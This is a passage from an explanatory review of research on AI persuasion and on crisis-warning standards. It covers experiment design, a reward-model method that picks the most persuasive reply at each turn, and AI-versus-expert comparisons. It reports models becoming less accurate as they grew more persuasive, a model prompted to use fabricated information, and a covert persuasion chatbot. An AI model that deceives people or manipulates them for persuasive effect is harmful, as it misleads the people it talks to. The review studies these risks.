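# How well AI systems persuade people and communicate in a crisis

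## What persuasion and crisis communication are and how they are measured

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to text. Some conversations with them change what a person thinks about politics, health or money, or what the person does next. Others take place when someone is in danger, ill or distressed and needs help immediately. Researchers who study persuasion measure how much a message changes people's attitudes, beliefs or actions. Researchers who study crisis communication examine whether people in danger or distress learn what is happening, what nobody yet knows and what to do. The two fields developed separately and use different measures, and a system can do well on one field's measures and badly on the other's.

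### Persuasion, manipulation and action

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication that they could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of it, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but people can also manipulate someone by playing on their guilt without deceiving them. Force is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues,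 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats forcibly narrowing someone's options as coercion and changing how the options are laid out as nudging.

Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits "persuasion" to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which makes manipulation a separate category. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) allows some overlap between persuasion and manipulation and emphasises covertness, since manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much broader definition that includes deception, attention hijacking and even the discovery of new ideologies.

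The broad sense fits the experimental record best, because a rating scale can show that someone's view changed but not why. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to apply in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Akbulut and colleagues had the same difficulty and called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", since the people who changed their minds might have been responding to fair arguments as well as manipulative ones. They could still count the manipulative cues in the model's messages, so their framework includes two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from any attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, whether or not it works, and outcome harm occurs when the changed belief or behaviour damages the person's own interests. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people, the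 frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so a low count is not evidence of a small effect.

Attitudes and actions also need to be measured separately, because an attitude is a number that someone reports, while an action takes at least some effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gave participants the chance to sign a real petition. It counted only those who completed the process on another website, which meant entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Noise in the 15 estimates could hide a modest link, but a second experiment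 with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation. A ranking by attitude change therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking by ability to get people to act.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering people. In post-training, developers train it further, on sample conversations or on scores for its replies, until it behaves like an assistant or, in some experiments, like a campaigner. Whoever deploys the model then writes a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's words. The simplest prompt in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational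 AI*, was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

That work, three experiments with 76,977 British adults, also shows the usual design. Participants pass a short writing test, learn which political issue they have drawn and rate their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to a condition. In the persuasion group, the model argues for a fixed position over two to ten exchanges, with an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants then rate the same statements again. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike at the start in age, politics, stubbornness and other traits, so only chance or the conversation can explain a later gap between them.

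The comparison group matters because people rarely give the same number when they answer a question twice. Extreme answers drift towards the middle, and talking to a chatbot may put someone in a more agreeable mood. Having a control group chat about an unrelated topic lets researchers subtract such changes. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the subject was impressions of autumn. Neither chat removes the wish to please, because someone who has just heard a case argued may guess which answer the researchers hope for. Follow-up surveys help because politeness is unlikely to explain a shift that is still present months later.

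Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side to read, with no chat. The effect they report is therefore what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and it is not comparable with an effect from a study whose control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Two thousand people rate the statement "The town should ban cars from its centre." Each group of 1,000 starts at an average of 45. Afterwards the persuasion group averages 54 and the control group 46. The persuasion group rose by nine points, but the control group rose by one without hearing any argument, so the effect is

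54 − 46 = 8 percentage points (pp).

Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the SD is 25 points, an eight-point effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. A weakness of this unit is that it depends on who took part. Among people whose answers cluster more tightly, with an SD of 16, the same eight points become 0.5 SD.

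Another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how much such results vary from sample to sample:

25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 5.8 to 10.2 pp. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group, the same eight-point gap would have an interval from −1.8 to 17.8 pp, which includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect. Adjusting for the first rating also narrows the interval. If that rating correlates at 0.8 with the last one, the adjustment cuts the unexplained spread from 25 points to 15, and the interval in the larger experiment narrows to 6.7–9.3 pp.

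The term "percentage points" (pp) can mislead because it covers several quantities. On a rating scale, an 8 pp shift is a change in the average rating. Most people may have moved slightly, so it doesn't mean that eight in a hundred changed sides. Simon estimates that ten points is about the distance from mild opposition to lukewarm. When the outcome is yes or no, the figure is a difference in the share of people, so if 30% sign a petition after the persuasive chat and 18% after the control chat, the effect is 12 pp. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give away part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point was one penny per person on average.

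Velez and colleagues report one result in several of these units. After a single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 of a point on their five-point scale, or about an eighth of its length. When the researchers recoded one question as a hypothetical ballot, the shift became 21 percentage points, which sounds far larger but comes from the same conversations.

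Dropout and reach also affect how far readers can rely on such a number. If more people in one group quit before the final rating, the comparison can be biased. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants dropped out at that stage, unevenly across groups in two of the four studies, though the main comparison held even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers. Reach, the share of the intended audience who take part in a persuasive conversation at all, matters more. Participants in these experiments are paid to talk, so the results measure the effect once a conversation is under way, not how many people would have started one.

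### Standards for crisis messages

Crisis communication involves explaining what is happening, reassuring people without hiding the danger, and advising them what to do. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, trains officials to do all three. The introduction to its manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2018), lists decisions people may face, including whether to seek medical treatment, treat the drinking water, leave home or keep a child out of school. They may have to decide quickly, with incomplete information, and may be unable to reverse the choice. According to the manual, the purpose of crisis messages is to "explain, persuade, and empower decision-making". Persuasion is therefore part of crisis communication, along with a duty to leave people able to decide for themselves.

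Six principles follow in the manual, each with a reason.

- **Be first.** The source people hear first often becomes the one they prefer.
- **Be right.** Accuracy establishes credibility, and it includes saying what is unknown and what officials are doing to find out.
- **Be credible.** Honesty should not give way under pressure.
- **Express empathy.** Putting people's suffering into words builds trust.
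- **Promote action.** Something meaningful to do calms anxiety and restores some sense of control.
- **Show respect.** Vulnerable people cooperate more readily with someone who respects them.

In the first hours of an emergency, it is hard to be both fast and accurate. People can send a message before they have all the facts if they state what they don't yet know, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

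In this tradition, officials should reassure people without trying to minimize their fear. CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, a checklist for officials, warns against over-reassuring and sets "calm concern" as the goal. The manual likewise advises that the level of public emotion should match the size of the hazard, so a soothing message fails when the danger is real.

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and concluded that a public warning needs five pieces of content: the source, the hazard, the place, the time and what people should do to stay safe. They considered "Get to high ground" too vague, because high ground for one household is low ground for another. The warning should instead name a height people can picture, such as the top of City Hall,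 or name the places to go. They also recommended that a flood warning name the streets that will flood and tell people elsewhere why they are safe, since most people who hear a warning are usually not in danger.

The review also says that messages should be specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate in style. A message can be certain in one part and admit what is unknown in another. In a bomb threat, for example, officials can say plainly that they do not know whether there is a bomb and that everyone should leave the building now.

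Later guidance has kept these five elements. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* lists them, and FEMA's *Alert and Warning Message Content* adds how severe and how likely the impact is. Jeannette Sutton, a warning researcher at the University at Albany, and her colleagues have used the elements to assess real warnings. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) records which of the five appeared in each of 6,080 alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022. Researchers can use the same checklist to assess a warning drafted by a language model.

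A message's completeness is only a proxy for its effect on readers. Before acting on an alert, people usually work out what it means, whether to believe it, whether it concerns them and what to do, and they look for confirmation from others. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls this process "milling". Mileti and Peek (2000) note that people largely evacuate or shelter when they see themselves in imminent danger and judge the action appropriate. Researchers therefore ask about each of these steps separately. Fischer, Huntsman and colleagues randomly assigned people to different warning messages and found that giving protective-action guidance in both text and graphics raised understanding, belief and the ability to decide, whatever the hazard. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton (2026) left out one type of content at a time and found that how much the omission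 hurt depended on both the missing content and the hazard. These findings rest mostly on questions people answered after reading a message, when they were in no actual danger, so they don't show who would have left home.

Experts disagree somewhat about how long crisis messages should be. CDC advises simple, concise messages because people under stress can take in only so much. Mileti and Sorensen list "keep it simple" among the myths about public response. Much of the conflict goes away once plain wording is distinguished from short content. Cain, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Improving AMBER Alerts*, tested the American phone alerts about abducted children. Few people opened the link in the alert. Among those who did not, plain-language versions beat the baseline message on understanding, belief and recall. Readers needed the content in the alert itself, in ordinary words. Officials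 do not always use such words. In written testimony, Sutton (2025) described neighbouring authorities that use "Set Status", "voluntary evacuation" and "evacuation warning" to mean similar things.

### Why a persuasive message can be a bad warning

Persuasion experiments measure how far people's views move in a direction the researchers choose. Velez and colleagues tested a covert chatbot that argued for a basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, and they counted movement towards the chatbot's position as success in both cases. In a crisis, by contrast, the hazard determines the right response, which differs from one street to the next, and Mileti and Sorensen judge a warning by whether people's behaviour matches their risk. FEMA calls a warning effective when people take the recommended action, which is closer to how persuasion is measured, but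 this assumes the recommendation is right for the person who receives it.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000, 2,000 people live in the path of a flood. A frightening, vaguely worded message persuades 60% of residents to leave, both inside and outside the flood zone. A precise message persuades 80% of those in the flood zone and 5% of everyone else, or 20% of the town. Measured by how many people leave, the frightening message is three times as effective. But it leaves 800 people in the flood zone, compared with 400 for the precise message, and puts 4,800 people who were safe at home onto the evacuation roads.

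Persuasion and crisis communication also differ in how much they depend on accuracy. Models persuade partly through claim density, the number of checkable claims they fit into a conversation, and more claims can mean more wrong ones. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it was at its most persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A political argument can still persuade people when a few of its statistics are false, but Mileti and Sorensen caution that even printing "Board Street" for "Broad Street" in a warning may lead people to doubt the rest.

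## Experiments on what makes an AI conversation persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested which features make an AI conversation persuasive. They found that GPT-4o persuaded most when it was least accurate. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

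### How the experiments separated the factors

The researchers varied five things: the model, its post-training, the persuasion strategy in its prompt, whether it received personal details about the participant, and whether the participant had a conversation or just read a message. They randomized each one separately, so the people assigned to the storytelling prompt were spread across small and large models, with and without personal details. The other factors therefore balanced out when the researchers compared everyone assigned to storytelling with everyone assigned to another strategy.

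Not every factor varied in every experiment. In the first, participants discussed one of ten issues with one of 13 models. Many then had a second conversation, with GPT-4o, on one of 697 other issues. The second experiment tested extra training for persuasion. The third compared four commercial systems: GPT-4.5, Grok-3, and the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o.

### Model size

Bigger models usually also get better post-training, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them more persuasive. To separate them, the researchers gave ten open models, which anyone can download, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chats. The models then differed mainly in how much computation went into their original training. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3) to the persuasive effect. The smallest model, with half a billion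 parameters, shifted people's views by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.7.

Among the commercial models, size predicted very little about how persuasive a model was. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points on average, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. By comparison, the trend across all models predicts a gain of 3.2 points from using a hundred times more computation than the largest current models, though that forecast extends well beyond the data. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison shows how much post-training can matter but not which part of it made the difference.

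### Training a model to pick persuasive replies

To study post-training directly, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of their own. The simpler one was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They selected about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict, and trained open models on them. This made the models 0.3 points more persuasive, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

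The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they already knew how far each person had moved.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the chat for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks were there to stop the model from latching on to quirks of the training data.
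4. In the live experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies after each message from the participant (20 in the third experiment).
5. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose someone objects to a congestion charge because they can't afford it. One candidate reply offers sympathy, another describes a discount for low earners, and a third tells a story about a commuter. If the reward model predicts that the reply about the discount will persuade this person most by the end of the chat, the system sends it and discards the others. This doesn't train the persuading model. All the improvement comes from selection, so the candidates need to vary.

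On the open models, selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, the 51% increase reported in the paper's abstract, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could plausibly do the same, but it would first need tens of thousands of conversations with known results.

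The commercial models gained much less from selection, about 0.6 points on an average of 9.8. The researchers suspect that heavy post-training had made these models' replies too alike for selection to matter much. They also think selection could have a larger effect than they measured, because all the candidate replies at each turn came from the same prompt and so followed the same strategy.

### Prompted strategies

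One of the eight prompts was the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven each described a way of persuading, mostly taken from research on how people persuade each other. In deep canvassing, for instance, the persuader asks open questions and listens at length before arguing, and in moral reframing the persuader ties the policy to values the listener already holds. The norms prompt emphasised that other people agree. The debate prompt used devices from speeches in the British Parliament, the information prompt asked for new and relevant facts, studies and expert opinion, and the mixed prompt let the model choose among all the strategies.

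| Prompt | Effect against the basic prompt, all experiments (points) | Effect against the basic prompt, third experiment (points) | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | – | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
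| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, which is the 27% increase given in the abstract. Both headline percentages are relative to a starting effect, so they correspond to about three points on the scale for post-training and two for prompting.

Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than giving the model no strategy. The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, and the strategy each prompt called for got the highest score in the conversations that used that prompt, though no human checked those grades.

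### Personal details and back-and-forth

Political consultants and their critics have long assumed that a message works better when it is tailored to its recipient. The researchers tested this in three ways. In the first experiment, they gave the model the participant's opening rating and written reasons before the chat. Later, they trained some models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The reward model could also use all of this information when choosing replies.

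Together, the three kinds of personalisation added 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of them added as much as a full point. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real but small. A model without the personal file could still respond to what people typed, so the comparison only measures the value of knowing about someone in advance. Adapting during the chat may still matter a good deal.

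Some participants read a static 200-word argument from the same model instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and conversation added 2.9 more. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. A nine-minute chat also contains more argument than 200 words, so the extra points may come from the amount of argument as much as from the interaction.

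Conversation's advantage over a written message had nearly disappeared a month after the first experiment. People who had talked to GPT-4o about one of the ten issues were still 3.2 points from the control group, and those who had read its message were 3.0 points away. The paper emphasizes that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, which fairly describes how much of the change lasted. The supplementary tables show that about half of the message's smaller initial effect also remained, which left the two formats nearly equal. Each estimate has an interval of a point or more on either side, so conversation could still have a modest lasting advantage.

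### More claims and less accuracy

To explain these results, the researchers had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in the conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The 95% interval on that correlation was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts. In a broader analysis of every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the combinations could explain, and for 75% among commercial models.

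A search-enabled version of GPT-4o then rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under the information prompt, the share of GPT-4.5's claims scoring above 50 fell from 82% to 72% in the third experiment, and Grok-3's fell from 73% to 45%. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the old one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

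Finally, the researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining every advantage. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade most, then measured the actual effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation, and rose to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or roughly seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

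However, greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasiveness. Accuracy falls most clearly when a developer or a prompt pushes a model to produce more evidence than it reliably can. A model with better access to sound evidence might not lose accuracy in this way.

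### Cause and correlation

The prompts, models and reward-model selection were assigned at random, so their effects on attitudes are causal. The number of claims in a conversation was not assigned, so its link to persuasion may not be causal. The information prompt also told the model to lead with its best evidence, use analogies and correct misconceptions, any of which could have made it more persuasive. In deep canvassing, the model used part of a chat of at most ten turns to ask questions, which left less room for arguments.

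Some results also fit poorly with the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5. Persuasion presumably also depends on what the claims are about and how well they answer the person's doubts. Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned seemed to be related to persuasion at least as strongly as the claim count was. This supports the explanation that AI persuades through information, without relying on a method of counting claims, but people who have changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned something.

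To test whether false claims themselves persuade, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than under the ordinary information prompt, and its effect on attitudes was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction barely changed what the model said. A second analysis compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found that those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Both results suggest that errors are a by-product of producing a lot of evidence quickly, though neither rules out that a well-chosen falsehood could persuade in a particular conversation.

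*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of evidence more directly, in an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories. One version of the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument. It reduced belief by 7.2 points less than the standard version (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). Another version kept its replies as short as possible, which halved the number of words and cut the claims by about a third, to 17.7 per conversation. Its effect was not credibly different from the standard version's, and was almost certainly at least half as large. For this topic, then, using evidence mattered much more than using as much of it as possible.

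Even this leaves some doubt about the effect of facts alone, because the instruction removed reasoning as well as facts. Forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse at conversation in general, an objection that Chen, Kalla and Le raised against an earlier experiment of the same type.

### A test on newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le had their own reason to question the information account. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports their two experiments with 19,145 people on two American policy proposals, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so their figures are not comparable with the average shifts in opinion in the British experiments.

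The first experiment, in August 2025, compared four models with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, a 30- to 60-second video raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers substituted a figure from an earlier experiment, adjusted to match the new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Only the immigration comparison is direct. It compares a video of at most a minute with a seven-turn conversation that included about 600 words from the chatbot, so it shows that a whole conversation persuades more than a whole advertisement, but the conversation takes much more of the viewer's time.

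In November 2025 the team tested a newer set of models, each of which argued against what the participant already believed. Compared with the control group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved an additional 18.7% of people to its side, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. Claude had also led in August. Hackenburg and colleagues had found OpenAI's models the most persuasive, but they tested none from Anthropic or Google. The order of models next to each other in the ranking is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage. The results show no sign that a model's persuasiveness simply follows its general ability, and the differences between companies again point to post-training.

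The information prompt, copied word for word from the British experiments, gave no overall advantage. It made GPT-5 much less persuasive, with an effect of 11.0 points compared with 20.4 for a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar fall in August, from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive with the information prompt in both experiments, but the differences could be due to chance.

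To see why, the team used one model to look for recurring tactics in samples of the conversations and another to rate all 4,790 for each tactic on a scale from 1 to 5. The information prompt increased the use of named sources and numbers, but conversations with more of these did not change people's attitudes more. Suggesting a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly associated with attitude change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Rebutting the person and admitting uncertainty were both associated with less change.

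These links are correlations within conversations, and the causation could easily run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a politician once someone has started to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps resisting. The prompt result is stronger evidence because it comes from random assignment. It shows that asking for more facts can backfire, and that a gain measured on one generation of models may not carry over to the next. It doesn't show that information is useless, since the plain prompt also let the models use facts, which they mixed with moral appeals.

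### Tone, feeling understood and arguing back

Another explanation is that people respond to how chatbots talk. Models trained on human preferences tend to be polite and quick to acknowledge the other person's view. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, examined this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the replies that succeed. They had three older models answer the same posts and used automatic classifiers to detect social signals such as trust, support and similarity. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often opening with "I understand your perspective". Trust was one of the rarest signals in the human replies that had changed someone's mind.

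Paid readers judged the models' arguments more likely than the human ones to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. But the readers were guessing how someone else would react, and no poster ever replied to a model. The study shows that models have a distinctive, agreeable style that readers like. It doesn't show whether that style changes minds, and the successful human replies used little of it.

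Comparisons between people and AI seldom show what makes an AI conversation persuasive, because the two differ in several ways at once. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview, describes GPT-4 writing eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also made more arguments and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries, and participants found it more pleasant to talk to. Any of these differences could explain its success.

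The British experiments assigned strategies at random, which gives clearer evidence, and their results count against tone as the explanation. Deep canvassing, the strategy that tries hardest to make people feel understood, came last. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that listening may work less well when a machine does it, if people doubt that it can empathise. But their 2026 comparison of AI with people weakens that explanation, because human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These persuaders chose their own approach, so this too is a correlation. The same research found that the AI lost its advantage over the best humans only when slowed to human speed, which also fits the idea that persuasion depends on how much a persuader can say.

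The listener's behavior also matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue for the opposite of each person's view, so neither argument quality nor writing style could explain a difference between the groups.

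People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed in advance or said it couldn't truly hold an opinion. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something that would not change its position, and so never rehearsed their own arguments.

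Participants' beliefs about their partner clearly made a difference, since those beliefs were randomly assigned. It is less certain that arguing less made people easier to persuade, because someone who is already being persuaded has less to argue about. Few people also have much at stake in exercise times, and someone who cares deeply about abortion or immigration may argue whether the partner is a person or an AI. In the British experiments, the consent form told all participants that they might be talking to an AI. A reluctance to argue with machines could therefore have increased all the effects in those experiments, but it can't explain why the information prompt was more persuasive than the storytelling prompt.

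## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

If a chatbot moves people's views by ten points, how impressive that is depends on how far a person would have moved them in the same chat. Researchers started making this comparison a few years before 2026, and the early results showed no clear winner.

### The record up to 2025

In 2024 Anthropic found its Claude 3 models about as persuasive as people, according to Linch. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on online debates in which each participant faced either another person or GPT-4. The researchers assigned opponents at random and, in some debates, told the human or AI debater the opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*. GPT-4 was more persuasive than people, especially when it had those details, according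 to the news report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. In the much larger British experiments published that December, personal details added less than half a point, so the benefit in Salvi's debates may have been specific to their format or partly due to chance.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader chatted with them and argued for either a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, improving participants' accuracy when it argued for the right answer and reducing it when it argued for the wrong one. The models' persuasiveness faded over repeated rounds, however, while the human persuaders' did not.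 An analysis of the wording suggests that the models sounded more certain than people did. That could matter a good deal in a quiz, where someone who doesn't know the answer has no settled view to defend and may trust a persuader who sounds sure.

Experienced debaters did better against an AI. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without seeing the debaters' names. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally scored it higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The raters were spectators, so the result concerns who argued better in front of an audience, though their own views tended to shift towards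 the side they thought had won.

The human persuaders in this early work varied a lot in quality. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that in previous comparisons on political issues, non-experts on crowdsourcing websites wrote the human messages, and that such messages can be poor. A tie with these writers is little evidence of how AI would do against a professional.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the comparisons of AI and human persuaders they could find up to May 2025. Of 112 records, only seven studies met their criteria, giving 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. They converted each estimate to Hedges' g, a difference in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. The pooled difference between AI and people was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. On a 100-point scale with a standard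 deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

The near-zero average across the seven studies seems to reflect large wins and losses that cancel out more than a series of ties, since about 76% of the variation between their estimates was beyond what chance alone would produce. The AI model, the topic and the choice between a conversation and a single message together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. That figure may be too high, because a formula with several adjustable parameters can fit 12 data points well by chance. Every estimate for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also came from a single written message, and every estimate for Claude came from a live conversation, so it's hard to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better format. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets the whole record as showing that AI systems have gone from matching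 ordinary people a couple of years ago to outperforming the best human persuaders now. The evidence that they outperform the best persuaders comes mainly from one set of experiments.

### The human experts, their pay and their preparation

For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for the strongest human opponents they could find. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team was led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers released the results in June 2026 and revised them in November under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

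In the first three experiments, participants gave the usual ratings before and after a chat about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. Each policy statement also included a drawback. A website randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader who was online, without revealing which. The two exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The AIs were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments of 2025.

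There were four groups of human persuaders. The first was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They received £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. Schoenegger and colleagues had offered the same terms.

The second group qualified through a four-round tournament. Over three weeks, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive advanced after each round. About the top tenth received invitations to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

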